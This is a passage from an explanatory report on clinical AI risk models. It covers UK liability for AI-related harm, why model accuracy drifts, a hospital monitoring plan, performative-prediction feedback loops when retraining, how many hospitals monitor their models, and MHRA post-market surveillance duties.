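The hospital has a separate duty to the patient that it cannot pass on to a supplier. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defect in the software. A trust is also liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It may be able to recover the compensation from the developer, which is easier if the contract includes an indemnity.

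According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a patient could sue the developer directly, for example if the company should have known that its model made errors that doctors would find hard to spot. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unclear whether software on its own is a "product". An ECG machine with a built-in model probably is, but the same model on a hospital server may not be. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

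If everyone took reasonable care and the prediction was still wrong, the patient may get no compensation.

A doctor who overrules a correct prediction is not automatically negligent. In Berz's view, a doctor has a duty to follow a model only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand why it made the prediction. Berz suggests that SHAP values could help doctors understand a prediction, although they do not show whether it is accurate.

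Even if the doctor was careless, the patient's family must show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of death, and treatment would lower it to 20%. Without treatment, 30 would die, and treatment would have saved 10 of them. The chance that treatment would have saved any one of those who died is one in three, but a claim normally needs more than one in two. Mandagere notes that courts might relax the test where AI's opacity makes causation impossible to prove, but the obstacle here is the treatment's modest effect, which would be the same with a fully transparent model.

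Good records matter to both the patient and the hospital in a legal dispute. If a hospital failed in its duty to keep evidence, the court can view the patient's case more favourably. The hospital should store the inputs, the prediction and the model version for each patient, and doctors should note why they departed from a recommendation.

In each group that answered the National Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the liability framework was insufficient or had many significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. They replied before the Legal Statement appeared, but the Statement leaves the question about software as a product unresolved.

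### What causes drift

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study, followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after hospitals began using them. Their inputs, thresholds and intended use stayed the same, but their behaviour changed. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, this can happen when coding, laboratory equipment, patients or earlier treatment change.

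A new troponin assay can detect smaller amounts of heart damage, so more patients have a "raised" result, including some with mild injury. Patients with a raised result on the old assay were generally sicker, so a model trained with that assay predicts too high a risk when it is given the new results.

A new heart failure drug can change both the outcome a model predicts and the inputs it uses. If the drug prevents deaths, a model trained before its introduction will overestimate the risk of death. Sacubitril-valsartan also slows the breakdown of BNP, so a patient's BNP can rise while the patient improves, and a model that uses BNP may wrongly show an increasing risk. The drug does not have this effect on NT-proBNP.

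A change of EHR can move a measurement to another field, change its unit or turn "not recorded" into "no". The predictions can then shift overnight even though the patients are the same.

The solution depends on why the model has become inaccurate. Recalibration can correct for the effect of a better drug, but not for a wrong unit in the data feed. A new assay may require the manufacturer to retrain the model. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan may already cover that retraining.

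### A monitoring plan

A hospital could start with a plan like this one and adjust it to how many patients it has and how soon their outcomes are known.

| What to plot | How often | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scores, and age of the newest data | Daily | No scores, or data older than the agreed limit |
| Missing values and typical range for each input | Weekly | A value outside the range seen in the silent run |
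| Share of patients flagged | Weekly | A change too large to be chance |
| What clinicians did after a flag | Monthly | A clear fall in the agreed response |
| Observed and predicted events, by risk group | Quarterly | A difference too large to be chance |
| AUROC, and calibration by sex, age and ethnicity | Yearly | A clear fall overall or in one group |
| Scores for the fixed test patients | After every update | Any unexplained difference |

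Analysts can also get alert fatigue if the limits are too narrow. If a hospital plots ten inputs every week and investigates anything outside the 95% range, chance alone will cause about 26 investigations a year. Limits at three standard deviations would reduce that to one or two.

Small numbers make drift hard to detect. At a hospital that sees 50 patients a month with suspected ACS and a predicted six-month mortality of 10%, the model would predict 15 deaths among each quarter's patients, but chance alone could produce anything from about 8 to 22. If a new treatment cut deaths by a third, the count would fall to about 10, still within that range. Over a year, the model would predict 60 deaths, with a range of about 45 to 75, and the actual 40 would be clearly below it. The hospital would detect the change 18 months after it began, because the last patients must be followed for six months.

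The plan should also name who can switch the model off. A committee can decide whether to retrain the model, but urgent faults, such as scores attached to the wrong patients, can happen overnight when the committee can't meet. A senior clinician and an IT manager on call should each be able to stop the display without asking the manufacturer. Staff then switch to the backup score, and someone has to test the corrected model before staff use it again.

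Hospitals also need staff time to make corrections. Carroll and colleagues cite research on AI-supported heart scans at 20 NHS trusts, where IT teams' limited capacity restricted how many technical updates they could make.

### Why a two-year model is slow to monitor

For a model that predicts outcomes over two years, such as CHARP, the delay is much longer. If a change makes its predictions inaccurate in January 2027, the first affected patients won't have complete outcomes until January 2029. At Amsterdam's volume, collecting about 100 events in the low-risk group would take another six months.

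Hospitals can detect a problem sooner by counting early events. Suppose six months of low-risk visits are expected to lead to about 100 events within two years, and past records show that a quarter of such events happen in the first six months. The hospital should then see about 25 early events, and it would have the full count within a year of the change. A count of 50 would clearly mean something was wrong, but 31, an increase of a quarter, could easily be chance.

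The hospital can check the model's inputs, the share of patients in each risk group and the model's agreement with an older score without waiting for patient outcomes. These checks are good at finding broken data feeds and changes in the mix of patients. They can miss the effect of a new treatment that lowers mortality without changing any of the model's inputs. A change in the inputs also does not prove that the predictions are wrong.

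The hospital also has to keep the model's logs long enough to compare its predictions with outcomes. The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act is too short for a model that predicts risk over two years.

### When successful treatment makes the model look wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients with a true risk of 30%. Doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents a third of the events, so 20 patients have an event instead of 30. The model appears to overpredict by half, although its predictions would have been accurate without the extra treatment.

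If the hospital retrains the model on these patients, the new version will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the treatment threshold is 25%, it will no longer flag them. Doctors will then stop giving them the extra treatment they need, and 30 in every 100 will have an event again.

Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the data a hospital would see after introducing a model with parameters θ. Ordinary testing assumes the data would be the same whichever model was in use. In this example, predicting 30% leads to a 20% event rate and predicting 20% leads to a 30% rate, so repeated retraining would switch between the two forever. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this kind of oscillation.

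With a treatment threshold of 15%, the retrained model would settle at a predicted risk of 20%, because doctors would continue to treat the patients. That would be an accurate estimate of the risk *with* treatment, but a doctor who read it as the risk without treatment might decide that the treatment wasn't worthwhile.

The opposite error is also possible. If doctors withhold intensive care because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die as a result. The model then looks accurate, and retraining makes it predict a higher risk of death for similar patients.

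The event count alone cannot reveal which problem a hospital has. It would also see 20 events instead of 30 if a new drug had lowered everyone's risk by a third, and in that case recalibration would be right. There are several ways to tell the two apart, all with costs:

- **Hide some flags at random.** The hidden group shows the risk under usual care. If the hospital flags 1,000 patients a year and hides 100 of the flags, about 10 more patients will have an event than if doctors had seen them all. This is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the flags help.
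- **Include treatment in the model.** Analysts can try to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. They need accurate records of who was treated and when, and they have to account for doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there is nobody to compare them with.
- **Retrain only on data from before the model was introduced.** This avoids the feedback, but the data become older each year and miss real changes in care.
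- **Compare patients just above and just below the threshold**, as in the Welsh study of kidney alerts. A sudden drop in events just above it suggests that the response to the flag is working. This withholds nothing extra from anyone, but needs many patients and reveals little about those far from the threshold.

The sensible first step for most hospitals is to record what staff did after each flag and avoid retraining the model automatically. If the event rate fell only among flagged patients who received the extra treatment, feedback from the model's flags is a likely explanation. If it fell by a similar proportion in unflagged patients too, a general change in care is more likely.

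NHS England faced a similar problem after the QRISK2 fault. Some patients on statins had a corrected score below 10%, the threshold for offering the drug. The statin had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could know what their score would have been without it. NHS England suggested explaining this to patients and letting them choose whether to continue or try stopping.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

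In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health IT policy. Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of those hospitals evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, puts the figure at 58.1% for the same year and adds that most of these hospitals did not continuously check for drift. The lower figure may count only hospitals that monitored most or all of their models, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* does.

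Even 58.1% may overstate how common monitoring is, since a hospital that checked its models once after installation could count as monitoring them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* is more pessimistic and claims that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

About three-quarters of the hospitals reported that several groups were accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four or more. A committee can combine the knowledge of cardiologists, analysts and laboratory staff, but the work may not get done if no specific person is assigned to check the plots. According to Richwine and colleagues, 74% of hospitals using predictive models in 2025 got at least some of them from their EHR vendor. These hospitals may need the vendor's help to obtain stored predictions or learn about a new version.

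### Great Britain's rules for manufacturers

Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers supplying medical devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor those devices in use. MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025) explains that each manufacturer needs a written plan for collecting and analysing information about safety and performance, including feedback from users. The manufacturer must also report its findings and update the report at least every three years for a class I device, every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes. Manufacturers have to send these reports to the MHRA only if it requests them.

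Serious incidents have shorter deadlines:

| Type of incident | Maximum time to tell the MHRA |
|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| Death, or an unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days |
| Expected serious decline in health | 15 days (previously 30) |

If an incident could have led to serious harm under other circumstances, it can be serious even though nobody was hurt. Indirect harm, such as a delayed diagnosis or missed treatment, also counts. A fault like the one in SystmOne would probably be reportable today.

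These rules work less well for gradual drift. One unexpected death rarely proves a prediction wrong, so there may be no single case that looks like an incident. Manufacturers must also report adverse trends, but they can only find a trend if hospitals send them patient outcomes. Three years between reports is a long time for a class I model, and the National Commission has recommended continuous monitoring instead.

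Clinicians can report problems themselves through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, though according to Browne Jacobson, many don't know that it covers AI devices. The 2025 rules do not apply to devices that a hospital makes for itself, which have separate MHRA guidance. If a British hospital built its own version of CHARP, it would have to monitor the model for drift without an outside manufacturer.
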